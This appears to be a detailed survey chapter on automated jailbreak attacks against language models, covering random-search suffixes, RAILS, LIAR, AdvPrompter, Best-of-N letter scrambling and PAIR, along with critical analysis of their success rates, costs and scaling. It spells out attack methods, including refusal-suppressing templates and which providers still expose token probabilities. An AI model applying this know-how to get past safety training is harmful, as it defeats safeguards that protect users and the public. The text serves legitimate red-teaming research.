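BEAST rarely broke Llama-2, but *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025; first released in April 2024) reported a 100% success rate on Llama-2-Chat, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and other models. Its attack combines a handwritten prompt with a suffix that a program improves by trial and error, without using gradients. The search contributed more on some models than on others, and the attack needs token probabilities that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now withhold for many of their models.

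### Trial and error with 25 tokens

The suffix starts as 25 exclamation marks after the request. The program then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random position and replace one or more neighbouring tokens with tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary.
2. Run the model once and read the probability that its reply begins with "Sure".
3. Keep the new suffix if that probability has risen. Otherwise go back to the old one.

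A preset schedule determines how many tokens change at once. A run lasts up to 10,000 iterations but ends early if the attack succeeds. The program can restart up to ten times, though one run was usually enough.

In the soup example, the first word of the target is "Happy", and the search might begin like this (the probabilities are invented):

| Iteration | Proposed suffix | Probability of "Happy" | Kept |
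|---|---|---|---|
| start | lamp river seven | 0.01 | |
| 1 | lamp clock seven | 0.008 | no |
| 2 | lamp river ladle | 0.20 | yes |
| 3 | cloud nine ladle | 0.12 | no |
| 4 | spoon river ladle | 0.31 | yes |

In iteration 4, the search replaces the first word after improving the third. BEAST can't go back to an earlier word like this. Random search can also try any token in the vocabulary, even one the model gives a very low probability. Most proposals are useless, but each takes only one forward pass. A full run of 10,000 passes is slightly longer than a BEAST run with k = 15 and about 4% as long as a GCG run.

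The suffixes are gibberish, like GCG's, and Andriushchenko and colleagues say a perplexity filter would stop them fairly easily. They tried drawing only tokens made of Latin characters, but this worked less well than drawing from the full vocabulary.

Narrowing the vocabulary did help the team with a related problem. In a 2024 competition, entrants had to find secret trigger phrases that the organisers had trained into five copies of Llama-2-7B. The team looked for tokens whose internal representations differed most between the copies. This left 33 to 62 candidate tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. The team won the competition by running random search over these lists.

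### Why the attack needs a template

GCG and BEAST score the whole target string, but this search scores only its first token. Zou and colleagues had rejected that objective because a suffix can make "Sure" more likely by changing the subject. Andriushchenko's team deals with this by putting the request inside a long template of rules. These prescribe how the reply must begin and be laid out, forbid the usual refusal wording, and tell the model to stay on the request. The search then only has to get the model to start complying, and the template guides the rest of the reply.

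The team wrote the rules by hand, adding them one at a time and watching how each affected the probability of "Sure" on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They adapted the template to some models but never to individual requests.

A long suffix can make the model reply off topic. In a test on Google's Gemma-7B, with 1,000 iterations per request, 25 tokens worked best out of five lengths between 5 and 60. With 60 tokens, the model often began with "Sure" and then answered an unrelated question. The longer suffixes also reached lower probabilities of "Sure" on average, even though they gave the search more tokens to adjust.

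### What the 100% figure measures

The team attacked 50 AdvBench requests that an earlier group had selected for variety. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. This is stricter than keyword matching, but the attack also used GPT-4's score to determine when to stop, so it could keep trying until it found a reply that GPT-4 scored 10. The 100% is therefore the success rate for an attacker who gets several chances per request.

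*JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark with 100 requests, used Llama-3-70B as the judge instead. The same attack succeeded on 89% of requests for Vicuna, 90% for Llama-2, 93% for GPT-3.5 and 78% for GPT-4. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the drop to a stricter judge. That may not be the full explanation, since Llama-3-70B had agreed with GPT-4 on all ten models when it judged replies to the original 50 requests. The new requests may have been harder, and the judge that scored the attack no longer decided when it stopped. The 90% on Llama-2 is still far above GCG's 3% in the same comparison, where Llama-2's prompt also included Meta's safety instructions.

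### Template, search or borrowed suffix?

The attack has a third part, which the team calls self-transfer. The program first finds a suffix for an easy request, one where "Sure" is already relatively likely, and uses it as the starting point for harder requests. The table shows what each of the three parts contributes, using the percentage of the 50 requests on which the attack succeeded, as judged by GPT-4. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

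| Model | Template only | Template and search | Template, search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | – | – |
| Vicuna-13B | 98 | 100 | – |
| Mistral-7B, shortened template | 70 | 100 | – |
| Gemma-7B | 20 | 84 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | – | 96 |
| GPT-4o, custom template | 72 | – | 100 |

On GPT-3.5 Turbo and Vicuna, the template alone accounted for essentially all of the successful jailbreaks, so a person could have pasted it in without running a search. On Llama-3-8B, adding the search raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. Llama-2 also needed self-transfer, which starts the search from a suffix that worked on another request. This raised the success rate to 100%, from 50% when the search started from exclamation marks.

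The choice of template can strongly affect how well the search works, even when the template scores 0% by itself. On Llama-2, the main template and a second one, built around an example of a compliant answer, both scored 0% alone. With search and self-transfer, the main template reached 100% and the second reached 76%, or 90% and 16% when judged by keyword matching. The template also mattered on GPT-4o, where the standard one failed completely and adding search helped little. The team then rewrote the template by hand, using GPT-4o's probabilities on one example as a guide, and the new version worked on 72% of requests before any search. They also had to change templates for R2D2, which had been trained to resist GCG.

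These experiments always include a template, so they can't show how well the search would do without one.

### Queries and minutes

On one A100, 4,000 iterations against Llama-3-8B took 20.9 minutes, or about a third of a second per iteration. With self-transfer, most requests needed fewer than 200 iterations, or about a minute, and fewer than 10% needed 4,000. The program was inefficient because it tested one suffix at a time and reprocessed the long template in every iteration. GCG scores its candidates in large batches, taking 18 milliseconds per candidate for Llama-2 on an A100, based on Zhao and colleagues' timings.

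In *JailbreakBench*, the attack needed an average of 2 queries to Vicuna, 3 to GPT-3.5, 25 to Llama-2 and about 1,000 to GPT-4. These averages exclude the queries used to write the template and find the starting suffix. They are a fair measure of how many queries an attacker who downloads both needs for another request, but they understate how many it takes to break a new model that needs its own template.

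### RAILS: random search without a template

RAILS (RAndom Iterative Local Search), which Nurlanov and colleagues published in January 2026, tests random search without the template. Each iteration makes 1,024 variants of the current suffix by swapping tokens at random, computes the loss of each, and continues from the best. This is close to GCG's step without the gradient shortlist.

The team compared this core search with GCG on Llama-2, giving each method 20-token suffixes and 250,000 evaluations. The core search succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 45%, a gap within the margin of error, so GCG's use of the gradient made little difference in this test. However, *Claudini* tested how well the methods could force a model to output random text with equal compute, and found that GCG did much better than both random searches.

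RAILS adds two things to the core search. The first is a loss that depends on which token the model ranks first. Suppose the soup chatbot always picks its most likely token, and the target is "Happy to help". Under suffix A, the three target tokens have probabilities 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, but "Sorry" has probability 0.6 as the first word. Under suffix B, each target token has probability 0.5 and is the model's top choice. A has the lower, and therefore better, ordinary loss (0.47 compared with 0.69 for B), but the chatbot would open with "Sorry" under A and with "Happy to help" under B.

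The new loss gives the target's $k$-th token the score

$$\ell_k = \begin{cases} C & \text{if the model's top choice differs from the target at any position before } k \\ -\log p(t_k \mid x, s, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $C = 100$. Suffix A now averages about 67, because its wrong first word brings a penalty for both later tokens, and suffix B stays at 0.69. RAILS gives this loss a weight of 90% and the ordinary loss 10%.

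The second addition is a selection step after the search. A suffix with a very low loss may still fail, because a model can begin with the target string and then refuse. RAILS therefore stores every scored candidate and picks 100 of them, half with the lowest losses and half from randomly chosen iterations. The model answers all 100 prompts, and a classifier checks the replies. Up to 20 of the successful prompts go on to the final test, where a different classifier judges them.

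With both additions, the success rate on Llama-2 in the equal-compute test rose from 42% to 80%. Almost all of the gain came from the selection step, since the rate was still 77% without the new loss. Submitting only one prompt to the final test gave 78%, but that prompt had already worked on the same model during selection. GCG had no selection step, so the jump from 45% to 80% mainly shows the value of checking many replies before choosing a prompt, which might help GCG just as much.

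The next table gives success rates in percent from Nurlanov and colleagues' main comparison on HarmBench requests, with borrowed figures for the older attacks.

| Model | GCG | Random search with template | RAILS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.9 | 82.0 | 90.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.0 | 95.0 | 92.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 90.2 | 82.9 | 100 |
| Qwen-7B | 80.5 | 78.0 | 100 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 78.0 | 87.8 | 100 |

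RAILS did better than the older random search on four of the five models. The RAILS percentages are consistent with a test set of 41 requests. If that is the size, each request is worth 2.4 percentage points and the gap on Llama-3 is about one request. RAILS suffixes also got past a perplexity filter more often than GCG's. With a threshold that would block 5% of real users' prompts, RAILS succeeded on 38% of requests to Llama-2, compared with 14% for GCG.

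A full run of RAILS is slow because it scores between 410,000 and 614,000 candidates, about twice as many as GCG, over 400 to 600 iterations. An attacker who checks the model's replies along the way can stop much sooner. The first success came after an average of 12 iterations for Vicuna, 61 for Llama-3 and 173 for Llama-2. The paper reports iterations rather than minutes, but at the speeds Zhao and colleagues measured for GCG on an A100, those averages would take about two minutes for Vicuna and 53 for Llama-2, excluding the time spent checking replies.

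Dropping gradients also makes it easier to attack several models together. A gradient is specific to one model's vocabulary, and models from different developers split text into different tokens. RAILS can pass each candidate to every model as plain text and add up the losses, giving more weight to models that still refuse. The team used this method to find suffixes on small open models, then tried them on closed ones. The highest success rates were 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo.

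No single set of models produced all three results. Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen together gave the first two but only 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo. Replacing Llama-2 with Llama-3 raised that to 22.0% but lowered the GPT-3.5 Turbo result to 61.0%. An attacker wouldn't know in advance which set to use. Suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better than longer ones, although the longer ones worked better on the model used to find them.

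### Who still shows token probabilities

Both searches need token probabilities, which OpenAI began to report in December 2023 for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. The limit of 20 was a minor obstacle for Andriushchenko and colleagues because a suitable prompt usually brought "Sure" into the list. Noise caused more trouble, since the probabilities varied when they sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, even with a fixed random seed. The search can then keep a useless change because its score happened to be high, and later suffixes have to beat that score.

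Two earlier, related attacks relied on a setting that lets developers make chosen tokens more likely. OpenAI had already stopped these attacks by changing the setting so that it no longer affected the reported probabilities.

Access has since narrowed further. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for token probabilities unless they turn the model's reasoning off. They can do so in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which implies that the first three can still return probabilities with reasoning off. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* on OpenAI's forum, a user dates the restriction to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model.

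In July 2025, Google announced that Gemini models on its cloud service could return output probabilities (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users later reported that this had stopped working on preview versions of Gemini 3 (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug and was told that the Gemini 3 models no longer return probabilities, by design (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*).

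Claude didn't expose its output probabilities when Andriushchenko's team attacked it. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, which covers using Claude with software written for OpenAI's service, still lists requests for these probabilities as "ignored" and the corresponding field in replies as "always empty".

Reasoning would make this kind of search harder even if providers showed all of the model's output probabilities. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it replies, and the first word of the reply depends on that reasoning as well as on the prompt. If the reasoning changes between runs, so does the probability that the search is meant to raise.

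Attackers can always read an open model's output probabilities, but against closed models that withhold them, they have to rely on prompts transferred from other models. On GPT-4 Turbo, transfer is much less effective than searching directly. RAILS reached a 22% success rate by transfer, while the direct attack reached 78% in *JailbreakBench*, though with different requests and a different judge.

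Transfer from a strong closed model can work better. Andriushchenko and colleagues used GPT-4's probabilities to find suffixes, then tried them on Claude, whose probabilities Anthropic had kept private. With one attempt per request, adding a suffix to the template raised the success rate from 0% to 68% on Claude 3 Haiku and from 2% to 70% on Claude 3 Sonnet. The same method never worked on Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus, even with 100 attempts per request.

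## Sampling many suffixes from a small model

BEAST and random search both use the target's output probabilities to decide which suffix to try next. An attacker who sees only the target's replies can skip the search and try many suffixes instead. *LIAR* (Beetham, Chakraborty et al., 2024) generated these suffixes with GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with no refusal training. The attack counted as successful on a harmful request if any of the suffixes worked. With 100 attempts per request, it succeeded on 97% of requests to Vicuna-7B but only 4% of requests to Llama-2.

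### How LIAR works

GPT-2 has 124 million weights, less than 2% as many as Vicuna-7B. LIAR gives it the request and samples up to 30 more tokens, each drawn at random from the 50 most likely, so every run produces a different suffix. In the soup example, GPT-2 might continue "Explain how to make soup" with "for a school fair, starting with the stock" or with "was the title of her first book". The attacker sends the request with the suffix to the chatbot and checks whether the chatbot refuses. LIAR doesn't adapt the suffixes to the chatbot. Most of them make no difference, but a few happen to put the request in a setting where the chatbot answers.

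The revised paper, *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), treats this as the mirror image of safety training. Developers often fine-tune a model to earn a high reward while penalising it for drifting too far from the original model. The attacker's version of that objective is

$$\max_{\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\rho}\,[R(x,q)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_0)$$

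Here $x$ is the request and $q$ is a suffix. The distribution $\rho_0$ gives the probability that GPT-2 writes each suffix, and $\rho$ is the distribution the attacker wants to draw from instead. The reward $R$ is GCG's loss with the sign reversed, so it is high when the target is likely to begin with a compliant phrase. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\rho/\rho_0)$ over suffixes drawn from $\rho$. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as $\rho$ favours suffixes that GPT-2 would rarely write. Penalising it keeps the suffixes readable, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty.

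The best distribution has a simple form, in which $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\rho^*(q) = \frac{\rho_0(q)\, e^{R(x,q)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Suppose GPT-2 could write only two suffixes, one with probability 0.9 and a loss of 1.84, and the other with probability 0.1 and a loss of 0.80. The best distribution gives the second suffix a probability of 0.24 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.95 when $\beta = 0.2$.

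Real suffixes are far too numerous to reweight like this. LIAR instead draws $N$ suffixes from GPT-2 and keeps the one with the highest reward:

$$q^* = \arg\max_{1\le i\le N} R(x,q_i)$$

This rule, known as best-of-N sampling, is also a common way to get better answers from a model without further training. Computing the reward would require the target's probabilities, but the actual attack uses only text, so it sends all $N$ suffixes to the target and a judge checks the replies for a success.

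### What the theory guarantees

Beetham and colleagues prove a bound on how far best-of-N falls short of an optimal attacker, one who always chooses the suffix with the highest reward:

$$\tilde{\Delta} \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho^*_{\text{unsafe}},\,\rho_0)}{N-1}$$

The numerator doesn't depend on $N$, so the shortfall goes to zero as the attacker draws more suffixes. The proof measures this shortfall using the logarithm of each suffix's rank instead of its reward, where rank is the share of GPT-2's suffixes that earn a lower reward. A small shortfall therefore doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds. With $N = 100$, the best suffix typically beats about 99% of what GPT-2 would write. If only one suffix in a thousand works on a request, being in the top 1% isn't enough, and 100 draws have only about a 10% chance of including one that works. If none of GPT-2's suffixes work, drawing more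 doesn't help.

The KL term can also make the bound useless. This term is large when GPT-2 would almost never write the optimal suffix, and infinite when that suffix contains a token outside the 50 that the sampler chooses from. If no ranks are tied, a direct calculation gives a shortfall of about $1/N$ regardless of the KL term. The same calculation would hold for a target that never complied, so we can learn little about refusal training from the theorem.

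### Results on six open models

The team tested LIAR on 104 AdvBench requests. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the six main targets. LIAR reached 100% on the other two, Falcon and Pythia, which comply with nearly everything. The 2024 and 2026 versions of the paper report the same LIAR figures for up to 100 attempts, and the 2026 version adds figures for 1,000.

| Target | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
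|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6 | 53.1 | 97.1 | 100 |
| Vicuna-13B | 10.9 | 31.4 | 79.8 | 99.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 73.9 | 96.2 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 9.3 |

Both versions of the main results table print 0.94% for one attempt on Vicuna-13B. This must be a misprint, since ten attempts can't succeed on more than ten times as many requests as one. This section uses 10.94%, which another table in the 2026 paper gives for the same test. The Llama-2 result at 100 attempts also differs by two requests in a separate comparison of suffix writers, which gives 5.8%.

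Generating 100 suffixes took 45 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading the models and other setup. This excludes the time the target takes to reply. Vicuna-7B took 0.19 seconds to write 32 tokens and 1.57 seconds to write 150, so 100 attempts take about a minute in total with 32-token replies and more than three minutes with 150-token replies.

The team judged success by matching keywords in very short replies, roughly the first 30 tokens, so a model that began to comply and then refused could count as jailbroken. In a test on Vicuna-7B, lengthening the replies from 32 to 150 tokens lowered the success rate at 100 attempts from 96% to 88%.

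Keyword matching also can't detect a suffix that changes the subject. If GPT-2 continues "Explain how to make soup" with "kitchens easier to clean", the chatbot may explain how to clean a kitchen. Beetham and colleagues acknowledged this problem and kept suffixes to 30 tokens partly because longer ones drift more from the original request.

LIAR also had mixed results on newer models. With 100 attempts per request, it succeeded on 7% of requests to Llama-3-8B and 18% to Llama-3.1-8B, but 96% to the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. It reached 59% on GPT-4.1 mini and 37% on GPT-4.1. Wrapping the user's message in a reminder to behave safely cut the success rate on Vicuna-7B from 97% to 60%.

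Since the suffixes are ordinary GPT-2 text, they should be harder to filter than gibberish. But the reported perplexities are hard to believe. LIAR's suffixes average 2.1, compared with about 95,000 for GCG's. The team also varied GPT-2's temperature, which controls how evenly it chooses among candidate tokens. At a temperature of 10, GPT-2 should choose almost evenly among its 50 candidates, giving a perplexity of around 50 or more, but the paper reports 2.96.

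### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. The chance that $k$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

On Vicuna-7B, a single attempt works 12.6% of the time. If every request had those odds, ten attempts would break 74% of them, but LIAR broke 53%. On Llama-2, a single attempt works 0.65% of the time. The same calculation gives 48% at 100 attempts and nearly 100% at 1,000, but the measured rates were 3.9% and 9.3%.

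The formula fails here because some requests are easier than others. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success on half the requests and no chance on the other half. The average chance is 10%, which would give a 65% success rate after ten attempts if all requests were alike. Instead, the first half reaches 89% and the second half stays at zero, for an overall rate of 45%. Further attempts on an easy request add nothing once one has worked. For a given average, unequal odds always lower the success rate over repeated attempts.

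The 3.9% on Llama-2 is 4 of the 104 requests. If those four accounted for all the successes, about one suffix in six worked on them. LIAR's 100 attempts therefore mostly found the few requests on which Llama-2's refusals were already weak. In the same comparison, GCG broke 24% of requests to Llama-2 with one suffix each.

The choice of suffix writer affects how unequal the odds are. The table shows success rates in percent on Vicuna-7B.

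| Suffix writer | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.6 | 53.1 | 97.1 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on medical text | 19.7 | 75.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, before chat training | 11.6 | 54.8 | 97.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 32.9 | 40.3 | 41.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 26.7 | 56.7 | 65.4 |

Llama-2 before chat training has more than fifty times as many weights as GPT-2 but did no better. The two chat models wrote the best single suffixes but gained much less from repeated attempts, which Beetham and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. A model that writes nearly the same suffix every time will succeed almost always on some requests and almost never on others, so making 100 attempts instead of one helps little.

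Lowering GPT-2's temperature has a similar effect. At a temperature of 0.1, one attempt worked 19% of the time, but 100 attempts raised the success rate to only 85%. The highest success rate with 100 attempts was 99%, at a temperature of 0.6.

### AdvPrompter: train the suffix writer first

LIAR spends no computation on improving its suffixes. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, spent most of theirs on training a model to write better ones. They started from Llama-2-7B without chat training and alternated between two steps:

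1. For each training request, search for a good suffix. The suffix writer proposes 48 next tokens for each of four partial suffixes, and the program scores them by the target's loss and by how natural they read. It then draws the next four partial suffixes at random, favouring those with low losses.
2. Fine-tune the suffix writer on the suffixes found, so that it proposes better tokens next time.

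The first step resembles BEAST, except that a separate model proposes the tokens and improves with training. This step needs the target's probabilities but not its gradients. Once trained, the separate model produces a suffix for a new request in a second or two, without a search.

On test requests not used to train AdvPrompter, one suffix per request worked on 33% of requests to Vicuna-7B, and at least one of ten worked on 88%. On Llama-2, ten attempts per request succeeded on only 8%. A second version, trained first on suffixes found for Vicuna-13B, raised that to 46%. Beetham and colleagues compared LIAR with a version whose Llama-2 scores match those of the first, weaker version. Even that version reached 29% in 100 attempts, compared with 4% for LIAR. These figures come from keyword matching. A stricter judge based on GPT-4 lowered AdvPrompter's success rates by 10 to 15%, and also lowered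 those of competing attacks.

Training took 16 hours and 12 minutes on two A100s for targets with seven billion weights. Beetham and colleagues put it at 22 hours. The number of requests after which the training pays for itself is

$$n = \frac{\text{training time}}{\text{time saved per request}}$$

Paulus and colleagues timed GCG at 20.6 minutes per request, so AdvPrompter takes less total time, including training, after about 47 requests. Beetham and colleagues reported slower training and a faster GCG, at 15 minutes per request, which raises the break-even point to 88 requests. Both figures compare elapsed time. In GPU-hours, they would double if GCG ran on one card. Against BEAST, at one minute per request, AdvPrompter would save time only after about 970 requests, nearly twice as many as AdvBench contains.

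AdvPrompter needs 16 hours of training, and it can't make up that time by writing suffixes faster than LIAR, because its larger model takes longer over each one (0.13 seconds compared with 0.08). It could still save time by needing fewer replies from the target. If the attacker makes ten attempts with AdvPrompter instead of 100 with LIAR, and Vicuna-7B takes 1.57 seconds per reply, AdvPrompter saves 141 seconds per request and makes up for its training time after about 410 requests. Its success rate would be lower, at about 85% instead of 97%.

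### Best-of-N Jailbreaking: change the spelling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea without a second language model. A program randomly shuffles letters in the middle of the request's words, switches letters between upper and lower case, and occasionally replaces a character with its neighbour in the computer's character table. "Please explain how soup is made" might become "PlaEse exPliAn hoW soup it mADe", which both a person and the model can still read. If the model refuses, the program makes a new set of changes to the original request and tries again.

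The attack needs only the target's text output, so Hughes and colleagues could test it on commercial models. They made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 HarmBench requests. GPT-4o judged the replies, and people reviewed every reply it flagged. This check is much stricter than LIAR's, although the reviewers counted partial answers as successes. The table gives success rates in percent and the reported costs, which include running the judge.

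| Target | 100 attempts | Cost | 10,000 attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64 | $3 | 95 | $321 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66 | $13 | 92 | $1,311 |
| GPT-4o | 49 | $9 | 89 | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | $14 | 78 | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18 | $22 | 64 | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 | $34 | 50 | $3,428 |

Plain requests sent once worked 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Resending a request unchanged worked much less often than changing its spelling each time.

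The costs are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't make clear whether they cover one request or all 159. If they cover all 159, each attempt on GPT-4o cost about a twentieth of a cent, which seems too little for a reply and a judgement by GPT-4o. If they cover only one, each attempt cost about nine cents, which seems too much. It is more reliable to compare 100 attempts with 10,000, where spending a hundred times as much raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 49% to 89%.

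The successful prompts are less useful than a good adversarial suffix. When the team sent them to the same model again, they worked only 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team also found no clear connection between the kind of change and the content of the request. The replies vary mostly because of the changed spelling rather than random sampling, since setting the model's temperature to zero lowered success rates by 1 to 28 percentage points.

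Beetham and colleagues show that the altered text has a higher perplexity than the original requests and argue that a filter would catch it, but they don't report how often the attack would still succeed with a filter in place.

Combining random changes to the text with another jailbreak reduced the number of attempts needed for the same success rate from 6,000 to 218. Hughes and colleagues put 100 invented exchanges, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These exchanges alone worked on only 6% of requests.

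The approach also works on images and sound. The team varied the font, size and position of requests shown as pictures, and the speed, pitch and background noise of spoken ones. With up to 7,200 attempts, they succeeded on 56% of image requests to GPT-4o and 71% of spoken requests to its voice version.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

Hughes and colleagues found that their success rates roughly followed a power law:

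$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the left-hand side is 0.89 at 100 attempts, 0.47 at 1,000 and 0.25 at 10,000, so it nearly halves with each tenfold increase. An attacker or a developer can use this to forecast. From the first two values, the formula predicts a success rate of 78% at 10,000 attempts, and the team measured 78%. Across the text models, forecasts from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 missed by 4.4 percentage points on average.

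A power law is slower than the formula for repeated attempts would suggest. On any one request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks by the same factor with each new attempt, which soon makes it tiny. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this on Hughes and colleagues' data and explained why the average behaves differently. Suppose that the odds of different requests are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average success rate after $k$ attempts is then

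$$1-\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = 1-\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Nine attempts break 90% of requests and 99 attempts break 99%. Cutting the failures to a tenth takes about ten times as many attempts because the remaining requests are the hardest. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent $b$ appears exactly when the density of requests with odds of success $p$ near zero behaves like $p^{b-1}$. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $b$ is about 0.28, so the density rises steeply as $p$ approaches zero, and a large share of requests have tiny odds of success.

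Llama-3-8B is an exception, since the attack's success rate on it rose faster than a power law. This fits the explanation, because Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request had succeeded within the budget, leaving no group of nearly impossible ones. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) repeated the attack on this model with 795,000 altered prompts and found that 3.4% worked. If every request were equally likely to succeed on each attempt, that rate would break 97% of them within 100 attempts.

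Requests that are difficult to jailbreak on one model are often difficult on others. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts each needed, and the rank correlations between most pairs of models were between 0.6 and 0.8. The correlations were lower, at 0.3 to 0.5, for pairs that included a model trained with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful replies. The attack still succeeded against that model on 52% of requests after 10,000 attempts.

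*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, the logarithms of the requests' odds of success follow a bell curve, which leaves fewer nearly impossible requests than a power law needs. The exponent then grows slowly with the number of attempts, so a forecast based on a fixed exponent will be too low at large numbers of attempts. A fit to 100 attempts predicted the results at 10,000 on open models with three to nine billion weights. Most of these experiments added random noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, but a smaller test that altered the prompt's characters gave the same pattern.

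Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were indeed too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates. They attribute part of this to their method, which assumed that any request that hadn't yet succeeded never would. Over the range they tested, the two accounts are hard to tell apart. For GPT-4o, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts reduced $-\log(\mathrm{ASR})$ to 42% of its value, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 reduced it to 41%. The difference would matter more to a developer predicting the success rate after a million attempts.

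### How much does feedback add in PAIR?

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), one of the attacks compared with BEAST in the one-minute test, adds feedback to this kind of sampling. An attacking language model receives the request and detailed instructions, and writes a prompt meant to get the target to comply. A judge checks the target's reply. If the attempt failed, the attacking model reads the history of prompts and replies and writes a revised prompt. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) points out that this uses many tokens, because the instructions and prompts are long and the attacking model rereads the history each time.

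PAIR also starts afresh many times, so its success could come from either the feedback or the number of different starting points. Beetham and colleagues tested this by giving PAIR 90 prompts per request, split either into 30 starts with three successive versions each or into 90 starts with no refinement. The target was GPT-3.5, the attacking model was Mixtral, and a model called LlamaGuard judged the replies.

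| Use of 90 prompts | Requests broken | Prompts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| 30 starts, three versions each | 98.8% | 7.2% |
| 90 starts, no refinement | 92.7% | 6.5% |

Beetham and colleagues conclude that most of PAIR's success comes from sampling. This is true overall, but refinement cut the share of unbroken requests from 7.3% to 1.2%. It seems to have helped mainly with the hard requests, where sampling alone gains least. The percentages fit a test of 82 requests, so the difference would be only five requests. GPT-3.5 was also an easy target. Refinement might account for more of the successes on a model like Llama-2, where independent sampling stalls early, but this experiment didn't test that.

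## A 2026 comparison of 33 attacks at equal compute

The papers behind these attacks used different requests, judges and time limits, so we can't rank the attacks by their published success rates. *Claudini*, which Panfilov, Romov, Shilov and colleagues first posted in March 2026, compares 33 published attacks purely as search methods, giving each the same amount of computation to make a model output ten random tokens. GCG came eighth, while random search, RAILS, BEAST and Best-of-N finished in the bottom seven. The team also had AI agents design new search methods, and the best of these had a lower average loss than any published one.

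### Why random tokens

In an ordinary test, an attack may do well because it searches well, because it has a good template, or because the target string was already fairly likely. To isolate the quality of the search, the comparison used ten random tokens from the model's vocabulary as the target. Each method had to find a 15-token suffix that made the model output exactly those tokens. The prompt contained only the suffix, with no harmful request.

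In the soup example, the target would be something like "river seven ladle cloud" instead of "Happy to help". With such a target, an attack can't benefit from chatbots' tendency to open with "Sure". The target tokens also don't help predict one another. After "Happy to", "help" is likely whatever the suffix is, but after "river seven", only the suffix can make "ladle" likely.

A solution should exist, because 15 tokens leave room for the ten target tokens and a short instruction to repeat them. None of the methods found one, so the team ranked them by how low they got the loss on targets that nobody had used to develop or tune a method.

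### What the compute budget covers

Each attack could use $10^{17}$ FLOPs, a way of counting that the team took from Boreiko and colleagues. At two FLOPs per weight per token, and with 25 tokens in the suffix and target together, the budget for a model with seven billion weights covers

$$\frac{10^{17}}{2 \times (7\times 10^{9}) \times 25} \approx 286{,}000$$

forward passes. A GCG step costs about as much as 515 passes, so GCG gets roughly 555 steps, slightly more than its usual 500. BEAST with k = 15 could complete about 120 separate searches. On the smallest model in the test, Gemma-2-2B, the same budget covers about a million passes.

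Attacks with the same compute budget can take very different amounts of time. At the speeds given earlier (18 milliseconds per candidate for GCG and a third of a second for random search), 286,000 passes would take GCG about 86 minutes and random search about 25 hours. Those speeds come from tests with longer prompts, so both times are too high here, but random search would still take far longer than GCG.

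### The ranking

The table gives the average loss (lower is better) for the best earlier method, for GCG and for the four attacks from previous sections. The uniform guess, a reference point that isn't in the study, is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. It equals the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size.

| Method | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-2 | Gemma | Gemma-2 | Llama-3 | Average |
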